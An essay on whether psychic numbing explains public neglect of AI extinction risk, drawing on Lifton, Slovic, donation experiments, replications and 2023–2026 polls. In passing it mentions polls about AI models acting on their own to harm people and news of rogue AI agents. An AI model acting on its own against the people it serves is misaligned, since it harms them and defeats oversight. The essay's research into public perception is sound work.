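# Limits of psychic numbing as an explanation for neglect of AI catastrophe

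## What psychic numbing is and how it has been applied to AI

Psychic numbing means that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. A report of one drowned child can upset a newspaper reader for days, while a report of a hundred thousand drowned people may upset the same reader only slightly more, or even less. Psychologists have used the idea to explain why governments and publics failed to act during genocides. Some writers on existential risk (threats that could end humanity) have since used it to explain why people give so little attention to AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity.

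The inattention is surprising given the warnings. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023). Leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yet the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) describes a public that "just stopped talking about the end of the world" and began using AI for office work and birthday parties. Six months later, Axios reported an online panic around a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as millions of people discovered that experts calculate the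 odds of human extinction.

"Neglect" of a risk can mean little worry, low priority or little action, and people can show one without the others. Worry is the concern people report when asked about the risk. Priority is the rank they give it against other issues, such as prices or health care. Action is what they do about it, such as voting, donating, signing a petition or funding research. A parent may tell a pollster that AI could end the world, but rank it ninth among national problems and never write to a legislator, and a lack of worry would not explain that inaction.

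### From Hiroshima to genocide

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term "psychic numbing". In April 1962 he was in Japan to study the country's youth when a visit to Hiroshima's A-bomb museum left him and his wife, in his words, "anxious, fearful and depressed". According to *Nuclear Minds* (Zwigenberg, 2023), a meeting with the local psychologist Kubo Yoshitoshi, which Lifton found unsatisfying, led him to stay and study the survivors himself. He interviewed seventy-five of them and based his book *Death in Life* on that work.

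Many survivors had shut off feeling. Lifton said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that people under very great trauma "either close down or open out". He called the closing down psychic numbing, "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Alvarez (1970) quotes his account of the survivor's logic: "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place". He thought the numbing was temporary and reversible, and that it protected survivors from permanently losing all sense of reality by letting them lose some of it for a while.

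Lifton later extended the term to people who had not been bombed. His article *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982) discussed the psychological effects of stockpiling nuclear weapons. In a 2022 conversation with the writer James Carroll about the war in Ukraine, Lifton said that the mind "instinctively shies away" from unprecedented destructive power, that authorities often encourage this, and that protest movements help people break out of it. He doubted that the numbing was ever complete. In the interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page, he says that people understood that the hydrogen bomb could end the world and then suppressed the thought.

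Lifton's numbing is a defence against horror and does not depend on numbers. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, tied numbing to the number of victims. He wanted to know why decent people had repeatedly ignored mass murder over a century. In 2004, he noted, the American network ABC gave the genocide in Darfur 18 minutes of nightly news coverage in the whole year, and CBS gave it three. He explained this neglect by a lack of affect, the quick and often unconscious sense that something is good or bad. He argued that people need affect before information means anything to them or moves them to help, and that affect comes from images and attention, which a death toll does not supply. He explicitly distinguished this numbness from Lifton's: turning off feeling had let rescue workers function in Hiroshima, whereas numbness toward genocide only produces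 apathy.

Slovic proposed numbing only as one mechanism that "may play a role" in many such episodes, and he said it needed further testing. He concluded that because feeling is unreliable, laws and institutions should compel governments to respond.

### Three curves

Slovic reasoned that if every life counts equally, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. One can also argue that concern should grow faster than the number of deaths, because very large losses threaten the survival of a whole community, with extinction as the limiting case.

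One possibility is that actual concern keeps rising with the number of lives at risk, but more and more slowly. This idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. The strength of a sensation often grows as the intensity of the stimulus raised to a power below one. In some studies of brightness the exponent is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Slovic applied the same kind of curve to concern for lives, which implies that we would hardly feel the difference between saving 87 people and saving 88.

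Suppose concern grows with the square root of deaths. Eight thousand deaths would then have a weight of about 89, and 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, a weight of about 89,000. Extinction would weigh 1,000 times as much as the smaller disaster, even though it would kill a million times as many people. The exponent is only illustrative, since findings about brightness don't determine its value for human deaths. In a survey about chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 annual deaths per thousand people, and the amount respondents would pay to avoid it rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. A power curve through those two answers has an exponent of about 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a square root.

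The flat curve shows scope neglect, which means valuing a problem almost the same whatever its size. In the standard example, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that each respondent pictures one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and chooses an amount based on that image.

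Compassion fade is the stronger claim that compassion and help decline as the number of victims rises. Slovic pointed out that the slowing curve cannot fully explain apathy toward genocide, because on that curve the first deaths provoke a strong response and later deaths never reduce it. So he proposed that feeling is greatest for a single victim, begins to drop at two, and collapses at some larger number.

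He relied on donation experiments for this. Kogut and Ritov asked Israelis to help pay for treating either one sick child or a group of eight. The target was about $300,000 in both cases, and people gave far more to the single child. Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic told Swedish students about a hungry girl, a hungry boy, or both, and the pair drew smaller donations and less positive feelings than either child alone. These results fit the better-known identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help one specific person more than unidentified or statistical victims. But the groups in these experiments had at most eight children, so the results are weak evidence for a curve that has to extend to billions of people.

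The terms in this literature are used inconsistently. Slovic called his falling curve "psychic numbing" and his slowing one "psychophysical numbing". *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualisation, uses "compassion fade" for the drop from one victim to two and "psychic numbing" for larger numbers. It also mentions a rival explanation for the decline, that people could feel compassion for large groups but avoid it because it distresses them and sometimes costs them money. This is closer to Lifton's idea of numbing as a defence than to Slovic's idea of a limited capacity.

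| How concern depends on deaths | Weight of 8 billion deaths relative to 8,000 |
|---|---|
| In strict proportion | 1,000,000 |
| Square root | 1,000 |
| Power of 0.22 (drinking-water answers) | about 20 |
| Logarithm | about 2.5 |
| Flat (scope neglect) | 1 |
| Falling (compassion fade) | less than 1 |

A person whose concern follows any of the rising curves, even the logarithm, still cares more about extinction than about any smaller disaster of equal likelihood. With a flat curve, they care equally about both unless another factor, such as vividness or nearness, makes a difference. Only a falling curve can make extinction matter less than a plane crash because of its size. Explaining neglect of AI catastrophe by its size therefore requires compassion fade, the most demanding of the three claims.

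The slowing curve can still make people somewhat less concerned about an uncertain catastrophe than its expected toll warrants. If concern grows with the square root of deaths and people then discount it by probability, a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths concerns them as much as the certain loss of 80 million people, although the expected toll is 800 million. People also judge by proportions. In one study that Slovic describes, respondents said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, but 100,000 when 290,000 were. Someone who thinks this way will be unimpressed by a project that cuts the probability of extinction by one percentage point, even though that would save 80 million of 8 billion lives in expectation. But a person can care little about small reductions in a risk and still fear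 the risk itself a great deal.

### How the idea reached AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the research on scale to the subject in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter of the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He retells the bird and drinking-water studies and concludes that when a possible toll grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million, the extra zero barely registers and people do not become ten times as determined to prevent it. This means that concern grows more slowly or levels off as the toll rises, and he does not argue in the passage that it falls.

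Yudkowsky also suggested that very large tolls, and above all the extinction of the whole species, "seem to trigger a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child hear of an existential risk and say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He thought they were responding to the description of the event and forgetting what it contains. Extinction includes the death of their own families, but they associate the phrase "end of the world" with prophecy and films. If he is right, people put extinction in a different category from smaller tolls, and a smooth curve cannot describe that shift. He called this "only an anecdotal observation" and added that there was as yet no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

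He also did not think that scale explained most of the inaction. His reasons why more people do not act on such risks included overconfidence, the lack of any remembered extinction, films in which the world gets saved, and bystanders who look to one another for a cue. He mentioned scale only in passing, as a preference for charitable bets that are more likely to succeed, whatever the stakes.

The falling curve also appears in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Quist, 2019), a post on Arithmetic of Compassion, a website to which Slovic contributes. The post discusses *End Times*, a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh. Walsh covers eight threats, including asteroids, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and holds that "our empathy actually erodes as potential death tolls grow". He bases this on Slovic's finding that sympathy can fade when a second needy person joins the first, and extends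 it directly to the end of civilisation. Although AI is one of the eight threats, his examples of numbing are nuclear war and climate change.

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) address AI directly in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, a literature review with no new data. Its discussion of scope rests on the bird study and on Yudkowsky's passage about the extra zero. They conclude that the public "may not be equipped" to grasp the magnitude of the coming changes and risks. But they also report that scope neglect is more common in decisions that feel close in time and personally near, which suggests that people who think of AI catastrophe as a problem for later decades should be less numb to its size.

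Psychic numbing also doesn't explain why people would neglect AI catastrophe rather than exaggerate it. A person with no feel for orders of magnitude may overestimate a danger as easily as underestimate it, so insensitivity to scale predicts poor judgement about AI catastrophe, but not neglect in particular.

Campaigners tend to leave out the numbers. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, writes on its page about the psychology of existential risk that people may consider extinction rationally "but they will not feel it". This is closer to Lifton's account, or to Yudkowsky's separate mode of thinking, than to any curve relating concern to the number of lives at risk.

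### What the explanation predicts

The strongest argument that psychic numbing explains the neglect of AI catastrophe starts from the premise that people act on a danger only when they feel something about it. Feeling is strongest for a single identified victim, weakens as the number of victims rises, and is almost gone when the number reaches billions. AI catastrophe has the highest possible toll and no identified victim, so on this argument people feel almost nothing about it, and even those who accept the experts' odds do not press anyone to reduce them.

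Psychic numbing predicts that people will report little worry about AI catastrophe, and less as the death toll in the question rises. An AI accident that kills a thousand people should therefore alarm them more than one that kills everybody. If polls find a lot of worry, a defender of the explanation can fairly reply that survey answers record what people believe, and that the feeling behind the belief is missing. The defender then needs a measure of feeling other than the worry people report to pollsters, such as the distress ratings that Kogut and Ritov collected.

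The falling curve implies that people give extinction a lower priority than smaller harms from AI. The donation experiments give reason to doubt this. When Kogut and Ritov let people choose between helping one child from the group and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. People preferred the single child only when they saw one option at a time. Prioritizing a risk means comparing it with others, and numbing was weakest when people could compare their options.

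Psychic numbing predicts that an appeal mentioning billions of deaths will raise fewer donations and signatures than one about a single victim, and that the people who feel most will do most. Even Slovic's own evidence raises a problem for the second prediction. Among the Swedish students, feelings and donations correlated at 0.52 for either child alone but at only 0.19 for the pair, so the link was much weaker with just two children to help.

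Changes in public attention are also hard to explain by numbness that depends only on the death toll. The toll in an extinction scenario has always been everyone, so such numbness should produce steady indifference. But public attention was high in 2023, low by early 2026 and close to panic that September. Lifton's version fits these changes better, since he expected fear of world-ending technology to be suppressed but to return quickly when events or a protest movement revived it.

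## Why studies of genocide and charity transfer poorly to human extinction

The numbing explanation assumes that compassion falls as the number of victims rises, and the evidence for this comes mostly from donation experiments. To explain the neglect of AI catastrophe, this effect must be real, and it must apply not only to the suffering of strangers but also to a disaster that would kill the respondent.

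### How solid the donation findings are

*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts et al., 2019) combined 41 studies of compassion fade, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 participants. People were less willing to help larger groups and gave them less help, but group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, the feeling people have for the victims. Participants who faced a larger group thought their help would achieve less and expected to feel less good about giving it. These expectations explained the drop in help better than concern did. Further analysis suggested that the expectations also affect concern, so feeling may still play a part, but partly as a result of thinking that help is futile.

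A person can likewise think AI catastrophe would be terrible but see no use in acting. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans how far various actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.78 for governments and 3.04 for typical citizens. Someone who thinks citizens can do little may never sign a petition about AI, however strongly they feel.

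Some of the best-known results have also failed to replicate. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated an experiment in which Small, Loewenstein and Slovic had raised more money for one identified victim than for victims described in statistics. They found no effect, and FORRT's online record of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. They also reanalysed 22 earlier experiments, in which the average correlation between identifying a victim and receiving more help was a weak 0.05. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the correlation was 0.002, practically zero.

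Those results concern the identifiable victim effect, and compassion fade could be real even if identification made no difference. A large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment varied both identification and the number of victims. The researchers recruited 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants were told about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and a picture, and said how much of an imagined $5 payment they would donate. Neither the number of children nor their identification made a reliable difference to donations, distress or empathic concern. Many participants offered the full $5, so the limit may have hidden a difference in generosity, but it can't explain why distress didn't reliably differ.

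Giving no more to eight children than to one fits scope neglect, but not the falling curve that the explanation of AI neglect needs.

### Numb, or unwilling to feel

When compassion does fall as the number of victims grows, people may be holding it back to avoid distress or expense. Cameron and Payne (2011) tested this rival explanation in *Escaping Affect*. They showed 120 students either one child or eight children from Darfur, and told half of the students to expect a question about donating. Students who expected no such question felt more compassion for the eight children than for the one. Those who did expect it felt slightly more for the one child, but that difference could have been chance. In another experiment, with 60 students, compassion fell for larger groups only among students who were good at controlling their emotions. Cameron and Payne also counted 22 earlier studies in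 which compassion did not grow with the number of victims, and 15 of them had asked for a donation.

People may feel strongly about AI catastrophe when they aren't asked to give anything, as in an opinion poll, but suppress that feeling when asked for money. They would then do little about the risk despite worrying about it a lot.

The evidence for this account has weakened too. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), including Slovic, repeated the first experiment with 1,177 Americans and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a donation request, and their mood also dropped further after seeing eight. The test was flawed because more than half of the participants who were told nothing about donating expected a request anyway. But the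 results don't support Slovic's idea of a limited capacity for feeling either, since both accounts try to explain why people feel less compassion for eight victims than for one, and this much larger sample felt more.

### Bystanders and victims

*Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2010) describes the problem of genocide as the inaction of bystanders. Participants in the donation experiments are also bystanders, and they are no worse off if they feel nothing for the eighth child. An AI catastrophe that caused human extinction would kill them, their children and everyone they know. Even a person with no compassion for strangers would have reason to fear it, so evidence that compassion fails to keep up with the number of victims doesn't show that fear for oneself fails too.

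The best reply comes from research on nuclear war, which also threatened the people being studied. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed surveys of adults and examined the gap between their beliefs about the horrors of nuclear war and their relative lack of feeling and action. Campaigners noticed something similar. *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained that activists' scare tactics had numbed many people, and recommended appeals to anger, love, hope and action instead.

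People can face their own destruction without feeling much about it, but the nuclear case doesn't show that a larger death toll causes this lack of feeling. Fiske (1986) begins *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* with a friend who has cancer and roughly a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis but imagines her death mostly in the abstract, believes she can't change her odds, and seldom worries. Only one life is at stake, so numbness to large numbers can't explain her calm. Helplessness and abstraction are more plausible explanations, and both could apply to a citizen who reads about AI.

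Potential victims are not always calm about a threat. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports a survey in which 42.1% of participants felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war, 45.5% thought such a war very likely in their lifetime, and 67.3% agreed that eliminating the possibility, at any price, should be everyone's highest priority. Agreeing with such a statement takes no effort, so the survey is weak evidence of what participants did. But many of them had an emotional response to a threat that could kill millions, which is the kind of response that psychic numbing is supposed to remove.

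### Future victims, disputed harm and donations

People may well be less concerned about the victims of an AI catastrophe, who are only possible victims, than about victims of famine and genocide, who already exist. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), people could compensate others who lost money. They were more willing to do so when the losers had already been determined than when the draw was still to come, although they learned nothing personal about the losers in either case.

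Even if AI catastrophe should leave people colder than genocide does, as a defender of the numbing explanation can argue, the effect comes from timing rather than the number of victims. It would apply equally to a future accident that kills ten people. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, so anyone who believes it will happen within their lifetime can already name victims, including themselves. It is still undetermined whether extinction will happen and who would have been born in later generations.

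Participants in charity experiments also have no reason to doubt that the child will die without the drug. With AI, experts disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen at all, so an unmoved reader may doubt the warning rather than be numb to it. News of genocide also arrives amid denials, but governments have done little even after the facts became clear, so doubt alone doesn't explain their inaction. That evidence doesn't help separate numbness from doubt about AI, where the facts are still in dispute.

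Most of the experiments measure donations, in which people give their own money to help strangers. People give up little when they tell a researcher they support an AI policy, and the policy would protect them too. They can be generous when asked about spending in this way. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans how much of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction, the median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought the world was spending. A defender of the psychic numbing explanation can reply that Slovic was always concerned with government policy, and that people have shown numbing when asked to act as officials.

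### Saving a share and saving everyone

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports a study in which 54 students imagined running the government of a small developing country and judged several aid and development programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these only with programmes for roads or jobs, and they rated the small-camp programme more highly. When the researchers then asked them directly in which camp it was better to save the lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger, and 42% had no preference.

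In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They sent it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. The researchers had excluded students who thought the plane would save more lives in small camps. The same number of lives seems worth less when they are a smaller share of the people in danger. In the first experiment, 4,500 people were 41% of the small camp but under 2% of the large one.

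The finding is less secure than it once looked. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, ran five replications with 4,799 participants in total. The plane experiment replicated twice. The roads and jobs experiment failed to replicate three times, and each time people preferred to save lives in the larger camp. How researchers describe deaths also matters. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues mention a study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars. Responses followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.32 when the researchers gave total deaths, and 0.99, almost strict proportion, when they gave the same losses as deaths per day.

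If concern depends on the proportion of a group that can be saved, people should be more concerned about extinction, because preventing it saves the whole group. On this account, the refugees in the large camp got less help because most of the camp would remain in danger whatever the official did. Extinction is more like the case of the single sick child, a group of one that the drug saves entirely. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) found that proportion was an important reason why identified victims receive more help. Proportion would reduce support for efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe only when people think of those efforts as lowering its probability by a percentage point or two.

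### The closest direct test

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports studies in which about 2,500 people answered questions about extinction itself. In the first study, of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, respondents averaged 6.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also leaned towards funding prevention over areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.43, where 4 was neutral.

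The main studies adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Parfit thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was much greater, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future. Schubert and colleagues counted participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

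Most people did not agree. Other groups of participants then read altered versions of the scenario. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
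|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

All of the increases were statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation.

These answers look like numbness to the largest death tolls, since the deaths of the last 20% of humanity seem to add little. An article from the British Academy describes a model that predicts this. In the model, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across, and because most disasters kill few people, they are sensitive to differences between small tolls and insensitive to differences between large ones. But the answers can't be used to distinguish numbness from concern strictly proportional to deaths, because someone with proportional concern would also answer as Schubert's majority did.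 With 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, which is four times the additional 1.6 billion killed by extinction.

Participants' rankings of the outcomes count against compassion fade. If concern fell as deaths rose, people should have judged the death of everyone less bad than the death of 80%. But 83% of the British participants who saw the original version, and 88% of the Americans, ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

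Schubert and colleagues attribute the results to strong feeling for the victims. They suggest that people focus on immediate death and suffering, and by that standard near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction. When the victims were zebras, for whom people presumably feel less, more participants noticed what was special about extinction. This interpretation is nearly the reverse of psychic numbing, though the researchers inferred it from the pattern of answers and did not measure emotion.

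These findings support one part of the numbing account, since people seem to feel little for the generations who would never live, and a description of extinction doesn't bring them to mind. This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that people respond to the phrase and forget what it refers to. But it doesn't look like a fixed limit on feeling, because a short reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Some respondents also discount the future without being numb to it. In his 2018 talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert suggested that many people are pessimistic about how good that future will be. Telling respondents that the future would be very good had a large effect, which supports his suggestion.

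Coleman and colleagues tested whether insensitivity to scale explains the low priority people give to preventing extinction. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The samples and questions differed, but comparison seems to lower the priority people give to extinction. By contrast, Kogut and Ritov's participants favoured the larger group once they could compare the options, and most of Fetherstonhaugh's students chose the treatment that saved the most lives when they saw three together.

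In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for reducing the risk to become society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Thinking about the city made the difference in scale easier to see, and this group's median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other group. But when participants weighed extinction against health care, education and other current issues, the two groups gave it almost the same priority. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour extinction risk, the average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the rest. If failure to grasp the scale of extinction were holding its priority down, helping people grasp it should have raised that priority.

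## What polls and science fiction show about worry over AI

If enormous death tolls numb people, few should say they worry about AI ending humanity. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...". Forty-six percent said they were very concerned (19%) or somewhat concerned (27%).

Earlier questions in the same poll could have alarmed people, since one mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time YouGov moved that question later, let respondents answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI alongside eight other causes of extinction. The total was again 46%.

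Worry later dipped and recovered. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults from late November to early December 2024, in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2026) found the same concern among 45% of 1,099 citizens surveyed between 31 March and 2 April. Weeks earlier, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had described a public that no longer talked about the apocalypse, so people had evidently kept worrying about a risk they seldom discussed.

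Several pollsters asked about the dangers of AI again in September 2026, after the online panic over extinction. In a Politico poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of Americans thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

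### How wording changes the answer

The difference between 45% in April and 73% in September may come from the polls' wording rather than a rise in worry. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is a weaker claim than that it will end the human race. News about rogue AI agents may also have raised the figure, but these polls can't show how much was due to the news and how much to the wording.

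Other wordings produce much lower figures. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, only 16% picked robots or AI, while 55% picked nuclear war. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Lakshya Jain (2026), director of political data at the magazine The Argument, reports that 27% of voters surveyed said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race, 41% were concerned.

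| What pollsters asked Americans | Date | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | August 2025 | 1,128 | 16% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race (YouGov) | February–March 2026 | 2,177 | 41% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |
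| Extinction from AI is likely (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 3,008 voters | 27% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, in The Express Tribune) | September 2026 | 2,064 | 63% |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | September 2026 | US adults | 73% |

Public worry looks different again when people are asked for a number. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Many people therefore consider the danger negligible, while half put it at about one in seven or more.

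The numbing explanation works only if worry is rare. No single percentage measures how worried Americans are about AI, but on each of the poll questions directly about concern, more than a third of respondents said they were concerned.

YouGov's 2023 poll also allows a cleaner test, because it asked about nine possible causes of human extinction and so kept the death toll constant. Even so, 66% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, 52% about climate change, 46% about AI, 37% about an asteroid and 25% about an alien invasion. If numbing depended only on the number of deaths, concern would have been similar for every cause. Instead, people were mostly more concerned about the causes they thought more likely. For example, 70% considered extinction by nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely, compared with 44% for AI and 25% for aliens.

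Before naming any cause, the pollsters had asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. It is illogical to worry more about nuclear extinction than about extinction in general, since the second includes the first. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more likely than the broader event that includes it. A named cause apparently gives people something to picture, so they worry more even though the death toll is the same.

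### Changes in some groups and not others

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A general limit on human feeling should affect both groups, so it can't explain why worry rose by 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives.

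Even if numbing limits how worried people can get, and politics determines how close each group comes to that limit, liberals were well below their limit in 2023, so something other than numbing was holding their worry down. Politics may also have held down worry among conservatives. President Trump has played down fears about AI, as The Express Tribune notes, and his supporters may have followed his lead.

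It is less certain how large the political divide has become. In the April 2026 poll, YouGov found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned about AI ending the human race, a much smaller gap than the one between liberals and conservatives. The Politico poll found that 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, but that question covered every kind of risk. Clearer Thinking, which combined 16 concerns about AI, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on the total.

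Age differences changed too. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the spring of 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%, adding together the "very" and "somewhat" answers in YouGov's tables. Each subgroup contains only a few hundred people, and the earlier poll first screened out people who thought extinction by AI impossible. Still, younger adults seem to have become less worried and older adults more worried, which a general limit on feeling can't explain either.

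### Worry without priority

Most people who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't treat AI as a leading political issue. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up 25% of all voters.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely, about 7% of that group ranked AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters. The published figures are rounded, so the group's true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Across that range, voters who expect AI to end humanity seem only slightly more likely, if at all, to rank it highly.

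Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters don't care, because a voter who ranked AI third would count as one of them. But the gap between how much people worry about AI and how highly they prioritize it is real, and it fits the prediction that people give extinction less weight than smaller problems.

Numbing is still a poor explanation for the 6%. Voters could name AI as a top issue for any reason, such as its effects on their jobs, their children or their privacy, yet few did. Numbness to extinction would explain why that danger adds little to AI's ranking, but not why concerns that don't require imagining billions of deaths also add so little.

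People also don't neglect every issue that involves mass death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below mental health and unemployment, but also below war and climate change, which can kill enormous numbers of people.

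Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. They expect a crisis to change opinion quickly, and Jain compares this with abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If they are right, experience affects voters' concern more than the number of potential victims does.

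### Whether reported worry carries feeling

Defenders of the numbing explanation can reply that people report worry without feeling it, and the April 2026 poll gives them some support. When YouGov asked respondents to choose every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared", about half the share who were concerned about AI ending humanity. Much of the reported worry may therefore be fairly calm. But only 11% chose "indifferent", and the question was about AI in general, so the answers don't show how people feel when they think about extinction.

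The same poll seems to show more alarm about lesser harms. Sixty-three percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), and 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, but only 18% about the end of the human race. A falling curve would predict this order, but so would ordinary judgements of likelihood, because people have already seen deepfakes and many doubt that AI will cause extinction. To distinguish the two explanations, a pollster would have to describe AI disasters of different sizes, tell respondents that all were equally likely, and measure their distress, which none of these polls did.

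Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to measuring what motivates people. They wanted to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes (jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk). Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages.

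Jobs ranked first overall and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and only fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This looks like what psychic numbing predicts, since the theme involving the most deaths did worst.

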